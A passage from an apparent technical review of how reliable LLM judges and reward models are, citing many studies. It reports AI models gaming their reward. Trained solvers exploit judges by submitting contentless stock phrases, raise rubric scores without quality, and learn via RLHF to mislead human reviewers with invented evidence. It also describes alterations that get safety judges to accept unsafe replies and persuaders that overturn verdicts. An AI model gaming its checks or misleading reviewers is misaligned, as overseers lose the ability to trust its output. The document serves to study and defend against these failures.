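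But if a binary judge flips verdicts at random, the share of flips that are corrupting will, on average, equal the judge's baseline accuracy. For example, if the judge is right 70% of the time, 70% of its flips will turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Any judge that starts out better than chance and ignores the quality of the objection should therefore have a corrupting share above one half, so the figures don't show that judges are worse than chance at telling good objections from bad ones.

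The study's worked example unintentionally illustrates this. The judge gets three of five invented items right, and a persuader then overturns all five verdicts, which also fixes the two wrong ones. Three of the five flips, or 60%, are corrupting, the same as the judge's baseline accuracy. The two figures have to be equal when every verdict is overturned, because the corrupting flips are then all the verdicts that were originally correct.

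To interpret the real 70%, then, we need the judges' real baseline accuracy on these items. The appendices give a baseline accuracy only for the invented example, so the best available answer is conditional. Take the persuader's average binary flip rate of 54.5% and assume that 70% of those flips are corrupting:

- If baseline accuracy was 60%, the judges gave up 64% of their correct verdicts and 41% of their wrong ones. They were worse than random.
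- If it was 70%, they gave up 54.5% of both. The objection's merits made no difference.
- If it was 80%, they gave up 48% of their correct verdicts and 82% of their wrong ones. They were telling good objections from bad ones fairly well, but still lost 22 points of accuracy.

The last case happens because there are four correct verdicts for every wrong one. When someone argues against every verdict, even a fairly discerning judge has four times as many chances to abandon a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one.

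Comparing the challenges with each other avoids part of this problem. The same judges faced the same items under every challenge, so about the same share of random flips should be corrupting each time. The rise in that share from 56–63% under the scripts to 70% under the persuader suggests that judges were less discerning about when to flip under the persuader. But the share could also have risen because the persuader caused relatively more flips on tasks or judges with high baseline accuracy.

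The study also overstates the result of its statistical test. It found that flips were significantly corrective in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge, and concluded that challenges degrade accuracy in the other 57. But the lack of a significant corrective effect doesn't establish a corrupting one, and in some of the 57, corrective and corrupting flips may be too evenly balanced to tell which is more common.

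### Which way do the flips go?

For the soundness of a safety judge, the flip to worry about is from "unsafe" to "safe" on a reply that really is unsafe.

The direction in which verdicts flipped depended heavily on the scale. On the four safety and toxicity datasets, 63–78% of flips on the five-point scale moved towards the more permissive verdict, compared with 39–51% on the binary scale. Binary flips leaned restrictive overall, but much of that came from the political tasks, where 86–88% of flips went towards "hedged" or "refused".

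*Jagged Judges* suggests that a judge can become more permissive gradually on a five-point scale, through intermediate scores, but has to reverse a binary verdict outright. That may be right, but base rates offer a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. A reply already judged unsafe can only flip towards safe. If a judge initially calls most replies unsafe on one scale and safe on the other, its flips will tend to go in opposite directions, even if it changes its verdicts equally often on both. The study acknowledges that it can't establish the cause.

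For someone building a safety filter, a more useful number than the overall flip rate would be the share of truly unsafe replies that the judge first rejects and then accepts after a challenge. The overall rate also counts harmless replies that the judge first rejects and then accepts, and those reversals are annoying but not dangerous in the same way.

### Steady judges weren't the ones that resisted

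Of these nine judges, Grok 4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mechanical flip rates, meaning they changed their verdicts most often on repetition. They also kept the most verdicts under challenge, at 79–81% averaged over the six kinds of challenge. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest mechanical flip rate, about 1.8%, but kept only 51% of its verdicts. GPT-5 kept the fewest, 42%.

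The rank correlation between mechanical noise and resistance to challenges is about 0.78. Nine judges from four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and models from the same company aren't independent of each other. Still, a developer who tested these judges only by repetition would have chosen Claude 4.6 Opus over Grok 4.1 Reasoning, even though Claude changed its verdict far more often when challenged. Besides the noise that repetition measures, a challenge also measures deference, which models may learn in training.

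Results on one task only partly carry over to another. Seven of the nine judges each had a similar pattern of weaknesses across datasets, so a judge that was especially vulnerable to claimed consensus on one dataset was usually vulnerable to it on the others. But the flip rates and the ranking of the judges changed from dataset to dataset. Models from the same company did not always share weaknesses either, as the two Gemini models had the least similar patterns of any pair.

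A judge can be unusually easy to persuade when the challenger is the same model. Claude 4.6 Opus overturned 70% of its own verdicts but only 47% of those from other companies' models. This is a concern in the running example if the solver and judge are copies of one model. But Grok 4.1 Reasoning overturned only 19% of its own verdicts, compared with 36% of those from other companies' models, and GPT-5.4 was about equally effective against itself and other models from the same company.

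### Disagreement among judges predicts flips

The best predictor of a flip was how much the nine judges agreed before any challenge. *Jagged Judges* calls this jury majority strength, the size of the majority behind the most common baseline verdict. If all nine judges rate a reply unsafe, a challenge is less likely to change any one judge's verdict than if they split five to four.

The average rank correlation between majority strength and an item's flip rate was −0.59, where −1 would mean that flips always become rarer as the majority grows. The correlations were weaker for repeating the prompt to one judge (0.42 in absolute value) and for swapping the order of arguments (0.37). The correlation with majority strength was negative in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, although it was practically zero in one (hedging on the five-point scale, with the adaptive persuader).

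This makes majority strength useful for deciding which items to send to a person, but it predicts how likely a verdict is to change, not whether it is wrong. Nine judges can agree on a wrong verdict, and a verdict they agree on can still change when challenged.

Judges also change their verdicts more often on items that human annotators disagreed about. One of the safety datasets records whether its three annotators were unanimous. Under claimed consensus, judges changed 26.6% of their binary verdicts on unanimous items and 37.0% on split ones. On the five-point scale, the figures were 40.1% and 50.8%. So some of the drift reflects items that are hard for anyone to classify, and it is arguably reasonable for a judge to waver on those. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because judges changed more than a quarter of their verdicts even on items where the annotators all agreed.

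### Did the study pick unusually difficult items?

Verdicts change a lot when a judge is challenged. Borderline items were deliberately chosen for several of the datasets, because judges would hardly ever change their verdicts on obvious ones. This makes it easier to compare challenges, but it inflates the flip rates.

They measured the effect with a control on one safety dataset, using the binary scale. They drew 100 items at random instead of choosing borderline ones, and about 20% of them were harmful.

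| Challenge | Borderline items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Expert authority | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Claimed consensus | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| Cycling | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive persuader (at least one of three) | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The scripted challenges lost between a quarter and nearly half of their effect, but the adaptive persuaders lost none. With ten turns and three attempts, the adaptive persuaders changed the verdict on seven in ten ordinary items.

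This second result is worse for accuracy than it looks, because judges are presumably right more often on ordinary items, which leaves fewer wrong verdicts to correct. If a judge were right about 90 of the 100 random items, at most 10 of the 70 flips could correct a wrong verdict, and at least 60 would make a right verdict wrong. The control covers only one dataset and one scale, so results on the other tasks may differ.

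The study didn't test human annotators over the same ten turns with the same persuaders, so it's unclear whether a model judge is easier or harder to persuade than the person it replaces. People also change their minds under social pressure, and a flip rate of 20% could be higher or lower than theirs. A human baseline wouldn't change the measured loss of accuracy, but it would matter to anyone choosing between a model and a human reviewer.

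The tasks also leave out mathematics and code, where a judge can check a step instead of weighing impressions. Flip rates were highest for detecting AI-written text, where the judge has only stylistic hints to go on. A judge that has found a specific error in a proof may hold its position better, but these results can't confirm that.

Most model judges today give one verdict, with no opportunity for anyone to object. The study's mechanical tests are the most relevant to these judges. The longer conversations matter for systems that allow appeals, such as a moderation service where a user, or a model acting for the user, can contest a decision.

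### Does pressure change the reasoning or only the verdict?

A challenge can change a verdict in at least two ways. The judge could reason its way to the wrong conclusion, or it could reason correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts its reasoning. Rechecking the reasoning would catch only the second error.

Chang (2026) argues in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* that models often give in at the last step, when they state their verdict. The study uses 454 short cases in which a model judges a claim about cause and effect. Some claims contain a classic error, such as confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In pilot experiments, models sometimes identified the confounder in their written reasoning but still labelled the claim "valid", particularly when the user had suggested that answer.

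Even frontier models that had correctly judged claims about an intervention's effects to be flawed reversed many of those verdicts when users challenged them. Each reversal is a false acceptance caused by the challenge, because the judge had already rejected the claim. These reversals are therefore more directly relevant to soundness than a flip rate that counts changes in both directions.

Choosing the judge that gives in least can be a mistake, because some models in the same study did badly even without pressure. Chang reports the share of valid claims accepted separately from the share of invalid claims rejected. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, rejected 60% of the valid claims about whether two things are associated. On counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid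 claims, against 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 was mostly hedging rather than accepting invalid claims, but a judge that hedges this often is of little use.

Chang adds a second model that checks whether the final label follows from the written reasoning and whether it merely repeats the user's suggestion. If the check fails, the first model generates a new answer, with instructions to be sceptical and ignore hints. The second model isn't given the correct answer, so reasoning that is wrong but consistent passes.

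That last point is a serious limitation if pressure changes the reasoning itself, and Islam and colleagues found that it often does. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, so every switch to the suggested wrong answer replaced a correct one. They checked both the reasoning and the answer for signs that the model had given in. On pathology images, the most affected model's reasoning showed these signs 95.7% of the time when the pressure came in a second turn.

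To test whether the altered reasoning was responsible for the wrong answers, they restored the models' reasoning from before the pressure and let them answer again. On a set of visual mathematics problems, 79.2% of the wrong answers became correct. This suggests that the answers depended on the altered reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The restored reasoning had led to the right answer before, and a model that reads a correct solution will usually copy its conclusion.

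Both accounts could be right, for different models and tasks. Islam and colleagues also allow for cases in which the reasoning holds and only the final answer changes. In the running example, suppose a solver insists that step 4 is fine. A simple consistency check will catch a judge that writes "step 4 has a gap" and then accepts, but not one that writes a new and mistaken explanation of why step 4 works.

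Letting the judge answer before it is challenged doesn't reliably help either. Grok 4.2 Reasoning switched to the wrong answer 36.9% of the time when the pressure came with the question, but 10.8% of the time when it came in a second turn, after the model had answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Seeing their first answer may make some models less likely to switch, as it seemed to with mild doubt on the five-point scale.

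### Stable verdicts can have unstable reasons

A judge's reasons can also vary without any pressure. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran four judges repeatedly on the output of two human-resources applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether the output followed its instructions, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone, and gave reasons for each answer.

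The verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time, but the justifications often didn't. To measure this, Shergadwala extracted the main point of each justification, such as a word count or a quoted phrase, and grouped the justifications whose points matched. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. If a judge's most common word count appears in four of 20 runs, its reasoning stability is 20%.

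Stability was lowest for instructions that required counting, at about 19% in the worst case. It was 35% to 83% for subjective questions such as tone, and above 90% when the judge had to find specific items in the text. The low scores for tone may exaggerate the problem, because the grouping was strict enough to separate 155 words from 156 and may also have separated two phrasings of the same reason.

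Different word counts are harder to excuse because at most one of them can be right, but they can still lead to the same verdict. If a review has 155 words and the judge's counts vary between 140 and 170, the review passes a 200-word limit every time, and the judge looks perfectly reliable. With a review of 195 words, the same counting errors would produce a pass on some runs and a fail on others. The agreement of over 99% therefore depends partly on how far the test cases were from the limit, and someone who wanted a particular verdict could choose a case close to it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, such as a word count.

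## What happens when answers are made to win the verdict?

The challenge experiments kept the text under judgment the same and applied pressure afterwards. An author can also write the text to win the judge's approval. The pressure on the judge is greater when answers are selected for its approval, and greater still when a model is trained to win it.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges mark responses as correct even when they contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The judge saw the reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. But the model stopped solving the problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words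 or parts of words). It wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, which the judge consistently marked as correct.

They then tested a range of judges on ten contentless answers. Some were blank or just punctuation, and the rest were generic opening words in one of four languages. The questions came from five datasets, including school arithmetic, competition mathematics and open-ended reasoning. Any acceptance of these answers is false. The table shows the false acceptance rates and each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test for judges that see a reference answer. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one dataset.

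| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | False acceptance, school arithmetic | False acceptance, competition problems (AIME) | False acceptance, all five datasets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
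| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Llama-3-70B and GPT-o1 are about three percentage points apart in accuracy, but Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of the contentless answers and GPT-o1 accepted 6%. Qwen2.5-7B was the least accurate judge in the table, yet it resisted these answers better than Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times its size. Resistance also varied by dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet did well on arithmetic and badly on competition problems, while GPT-4o did the opposite, so a developer who tested either judge on one dataset could easily have missed the weakness.

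Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It lowered the false acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better where the judge could grade an answer using the reference answer alone. On school arithmetic, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning, where a judge often needs to see the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

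### Did the retrained judge hold up?

Zhao and colleagues also trained two judges, called Master-RM, to reject answers with no content. They started with 160,000 judged answers that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They then added 20,000 answers labelled "incorrect", each of which was only the first sentence of a model's solution. None of the added examples matched any of the ten test answers.

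The smaller Master-RM accepted contentless answers 0.1% of the time, with a worst case of 2.9%. The larger one accepted them 0.8% of the time, with a worst case of 5.4%. Neither lost ordinary accuracy as a result, scoring 94.5% and 95.2% respectively on VerifyBench.

Much of the improvement probably came from ordinary training as a judge rather than from the extra 20,000 examples. Multi-sub RM started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model as the smaller Master-RM but was trained without those examples. It accepted contentless answers 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, though the untrained model used a different prompt, so the comparison isn't exact. The added examples mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

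Inputs found later might still fool Master-RM. The published rates come from its makers' own tests on a fixed list of inputs, which resembles the added training examples. Zhao and colleagues also showed that a program can find new inputs of this kind automatically, including one that fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic problems. They note that they only covered phrases that open a solution, and that phrases from later in a solution might also mislead a judge. Stronger evidence would come from people who didn't build Master-RM searching for inputs that fool it, with a stated attack budget.

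*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a later audit, tested seven judges, not including Master-RM, on 14 kinds of contentless answer, 13 of them from a different study. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14. xVerify, a judge with half a billion parameters, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. So this weakness isn't universal, and at least one recent model mostly lacks it.

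A false acceptance rate, like accuracy, holds only for the conditions of the test. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly accepted one stock phrase as an answer on 86% of the problems in Lyu's audit, but on 4 to 24% in Zhao's, depending on the dataset. The two studies used different problems and probably different prompts.

### Safety judges and altered replies

Answers with real content can also fool a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 replies to harmful requests, half of which human annotators had labeled unsafe. They first had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, such as a list, a news report or a story. New human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which replies were safe. They then altered the replies to mislead the judges, for instance by adding harmless text while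 leaving the harmful content in place.

| Judge | Accuracy, original replies | Unsafe replies accepted: original | Rewritten as a story | Most effective alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 83% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original replies and the worst on the altered ones, where it called all 100 replies safe. HarmBench's judge looked the most robust to deliberate changes, but in a further test with much longer additions it accepted 94% of the unsafe replies. A change of style that wasn't designed to deceive tripled its error rate. With only 50 unsafe replies, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the rise in WildGuard's share of unsafe replies accepted, from 2% to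 100%, is far too large to be due to chance.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested judges more broadly with a system called RobustJudge. It runs 15 attacks and seven defences on eight tasks, including translation, summarisation and programming. The attacker can change only the submitted response, not the judge's instructions or internal workings, or any competing response. RobustJudge also measures the quality of each response separately with automatic metrics, which helps distinguish a manipulated score from a deserved one.

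Several attacks succeeded often across tasks and models. The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference, even though all the versions tested were clear and well structured. JudgeLM-13B, a small open model trained for judging, resisted the attacks about as well as GPT-4o. Some defences helped, but often reduced accuracy or convenience.

Li and colleagues tested attacks on a commercial judging service on Alibaba's PAI platform. The standard attacks failed, but combining two of them changed the service's verdicts. The researchers reported the flaw to Alibaba.

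These results describe models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current judges. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised judges for a different weakness. It found that they seldom change a safety assessment when the context or the definition of safety differs from what they learned in training. Such a judge may be harder to persuade, but it will also get some cases wrong because it ignores relevant facts. The study doesn't show how these judges would perform against the alterations above.

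### The best of a hundred

Suppose a solver writes 100 answers and the system submits the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each answer's score is its quality plus an error, S = Q + E, where Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

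Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winner's lead over the mean score, on average. The winner's quality is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and error in its favour adds another 1.77, so the gain in score is twice the gain in quality. Selection still helped, because a random answer would have had average quality, but a perfect judge would have found one 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

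The general rule appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

E[Q | S = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

A noisier judge widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth of the winner's score reflects quality. The winning score rises to about 5.6, and the winner's quality falls to about 1.1.

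These are averages, but a verdict depends on whether a particular answer is good enough. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if its quality is at least 2. In the original example, about 63% of answers that score 3.55 have a quality below 2, so a system that accepted them because of their score would usually be wrong.

In this model, drawing more answers improves the winner's quality but also widens the gap between its score and its quality. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the winner's quality rises from 1.77 to about 2.7, and the error in its score rises by the same amount.

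### When selection gains nothing

That reassuring result depends on how the error is distributed. Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large errors are still uncommon but far less rare than under a normal distribution.

If a score is the sum of quality and error, and the two are independent standard normal variables, the chance of an error of at least 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴. The chance that quality and error are both at least 5, which also gives a score of at least 10, is about 8 in 10¹⁴, or ten billion times greater. High scores therefore come from answers that are good and that the judge also overrates.

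If the error has a heavy tail, with Pr(E > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1, then an error above 10 has a chance of one in a thousand. A quality above 4 together with an error above 6 has a chance of about 1.5 in ten million, because high quality is still as rare as before. Nearly every very high score now comes from a huge error, and the answer's quality is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume that quality and error are independent, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back toward the average quality of all answers. If instead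 the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the answers that reach the required score grows without bound.

It's unclear how often real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. Both models' scores looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but one model's scores were ambiguous on random text. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but don't prove them. Independence is a bigger problem, because Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes larger errors on them, and those answers also differ in quality from shorter ones.

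A bounded score rules out enormous errors, and an accept-or-reject verdict is the simplest bounded score. But such a verdict doesn't fix selection, because false answers that pass are tied with correct ones, which leads to the ceiling in Iyengar's formula.

### Two formulas for overoptimisation

Training goes further than selection because it changes the solver. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of how this affects answer quality. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models, the judges, to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against one of these judges and measured how the gold score changed.

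They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P₀(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation and P₀(x) its probability before. It is zero if nothing has changed. With d = √KL, and with the gold score set to 0 at the start, the results fitted two formulas:

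- for picking the best of n answers, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that gain. Both coefficients depend on the judge and the method. In both cases, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the judge's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this pattern overoptimisation.

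The formulas also give the points where the gains peak and disappear. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. That is hard to reach by sampling alone, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, the formula would put its return to the starting level at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gains at e times that distance (about 2.7 times). It needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, but it can also reach much larger distances, because each training step builds on the one before.

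As the best-of-100 example showed, quality never declines as the score rises if the judge's error is independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues did see quality decline, so their judges' errors must not have fit that model.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how this happens by treating a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Selecting a single winning answer exploits both bias and noise. Training mostly exploits bias, because a bias towards certain features rewards them on every problem, while noise can't be predicted from the text. This failure is usually called reward hacking, which the study defines as optimisation that raises the bias part of the score instead of the quality part. If producing the favoured features makes answers worse, quality will fall as the score rises.

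Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty guarantees nothing if errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can then get an arbitrarily high average score through rare, huge errors while its KL divergence stays very small.

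These formulas are now mainly of historical interest. The language models were from the GPT-3 family, the largest judge had three billion parameters, and the gold standard was itself a model. The team proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they checked it on up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But the coefficients have to be measured again for each judge, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of more preference data.

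### Training against a rubric

Newer experiments use language models as judges, often with a rubric that lists weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such rewards on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but did not influence training.

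Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. To see the effect of training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria the judge had started crediting since the last check, 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Medical: share of new credits that were wrong | Science: share of new credits that were wrong |
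|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench, a separate medical test, showed that quality fell under the weak judge. The model trained against that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's own scores didn't reveal the decline, as they kept rising until the last checks. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The rise in the share of wrong credits under the weak judge is weaker evidence of a decline, because part of it could have occurred as the model ran out of real improvements. Wrong credits would then make up a larger share of the new ones even if their number stayed the same.

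The judge made ordinary errors: it gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted something on the right topic that missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model seems to have learned to trigger more of these errors rather than to exploit a new kind of weakness.

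A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem, because a rubric can leave things out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A judge that applies such a rubric perfectly is sound for the claim "this response meets these criteria", but it can still accept poor medical answers.

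This evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the panel consists of models that may share blind spots with the judges. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, similarly found that the models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing responses that a stronger judge rated as better.

This can happen without changing the trained model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote another system's prompt to improve a judge's scores. The optimiser ended up wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the scores without adding substance. Similarly, the judge's developers had tuned it until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it agreed only 51.9% of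 the time on the full set of 54.

### Which error does training find?

A judge may have many flaws, but training will exploit only some of them. Lyu and colleagues argue that training first exploits the flaw that yields reward most often at the start. A flaw matters only if the solver sometimes produces an answer that triggers it and the judge then accepts that answer. They measure how often each happens, multiply the two rates, and call the product exposure.

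For example, suppose a training step uses 256 answers, and 2% of them are the same contentless answer. If the judge accepts that answer 60% of the time, the solver receives about three rewards per step for it. If the judge accepts another contentless answer 95% of the time, but the solver writes it only once in a thousand answers, the solver receives about one reward every four steps for it. Training should therefore favor the first answer, even though the second would rank as the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone.

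The experiments supported this. In each of 36 main runs, a small model trained for 300 steps with one of seven judges as its only source of reward. In 12 runs, the model learned to exploit a contentless answer. The first such answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six. In four further runs, a rule blocked one kind of contentless answer, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. The model learned to exploit another kind in all four.

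High accuracy did not protect judges from being exploited. One judge was a more accurate version of another, scoring 97.9% against 93.3% on a balanced test of the solver's own answers. On hard problems, the solver learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, and the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge happened to accept two of the contentless answers far more often.

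Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the training method helps explain why. The solver writes eight answers to each problem, and the method adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a contentless answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its adjusted reward is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each accepted answer receives only about 0.5. A false acceptance therefore influences training most on problems where the solver's genuine answers rarely earn a reward.

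The solver almost never wrote contentless answers on its own, however. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in about 175,000 responses, and no exploitation appeared in runs without intervention. To study exploitation, they first taught the solver to write such answers occasionally, in most runs by replacing about a quarter of its preliminary training examples. Six runs with a much smaller share, 3 to 3.8%, gave the same result. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which flaw the solver learns to exploit first, but weak evidence about how often training leads to exploitation at all. It can happen without planted answers, as in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues ran into.

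### People accept more wrong answers too

Human reviewers would notice a blank answer, but training against an imperfect judge can also produce errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model that has learned from human ratings.

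They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program.

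Training made the models' answers more convincing but barely more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers on items the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
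| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers chose between two answers, so guessing would have led them to accept a wrong one about half the time. After the model was trained, they accepted wrong answers on these items more than half the time. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

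The programming reward was weak by design, so it's not surprising that a model learned to pass two easy tests without solving the problem. The question-answering results are harder to dismiss because the reward came from ordinary human ratings. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness in a comparison run, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, made the wrong answers more misleading.

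Both models are now old and had about seven billion parameters, and people with more time or better tools might catch more errors. But the reviewers weren't careless, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before training.

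## Do long or difficult inputs weaken a judge by themselves?

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is challenging them or optimising against them, and they tend to make more on long or difficult inputs. Length, the number of reasoning steps and a lack of domain knowledge could each cause this. In the running example, the solver could pad a solution with remarks that add no mathematics, write a proof with 100 steps instead of ten, or cite a theorem the judge has never seen.

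Long inputs are often difficult, but short ones can be too. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C program of about a dozen lines that takes a non-negative whole number and keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches zero. An odd number skips past zero and wraps around to a huge value, so the program never stops. The answer from Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, mentioned the wraparound but still concluded that the program must stop.

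### Longer programs and longer proofs

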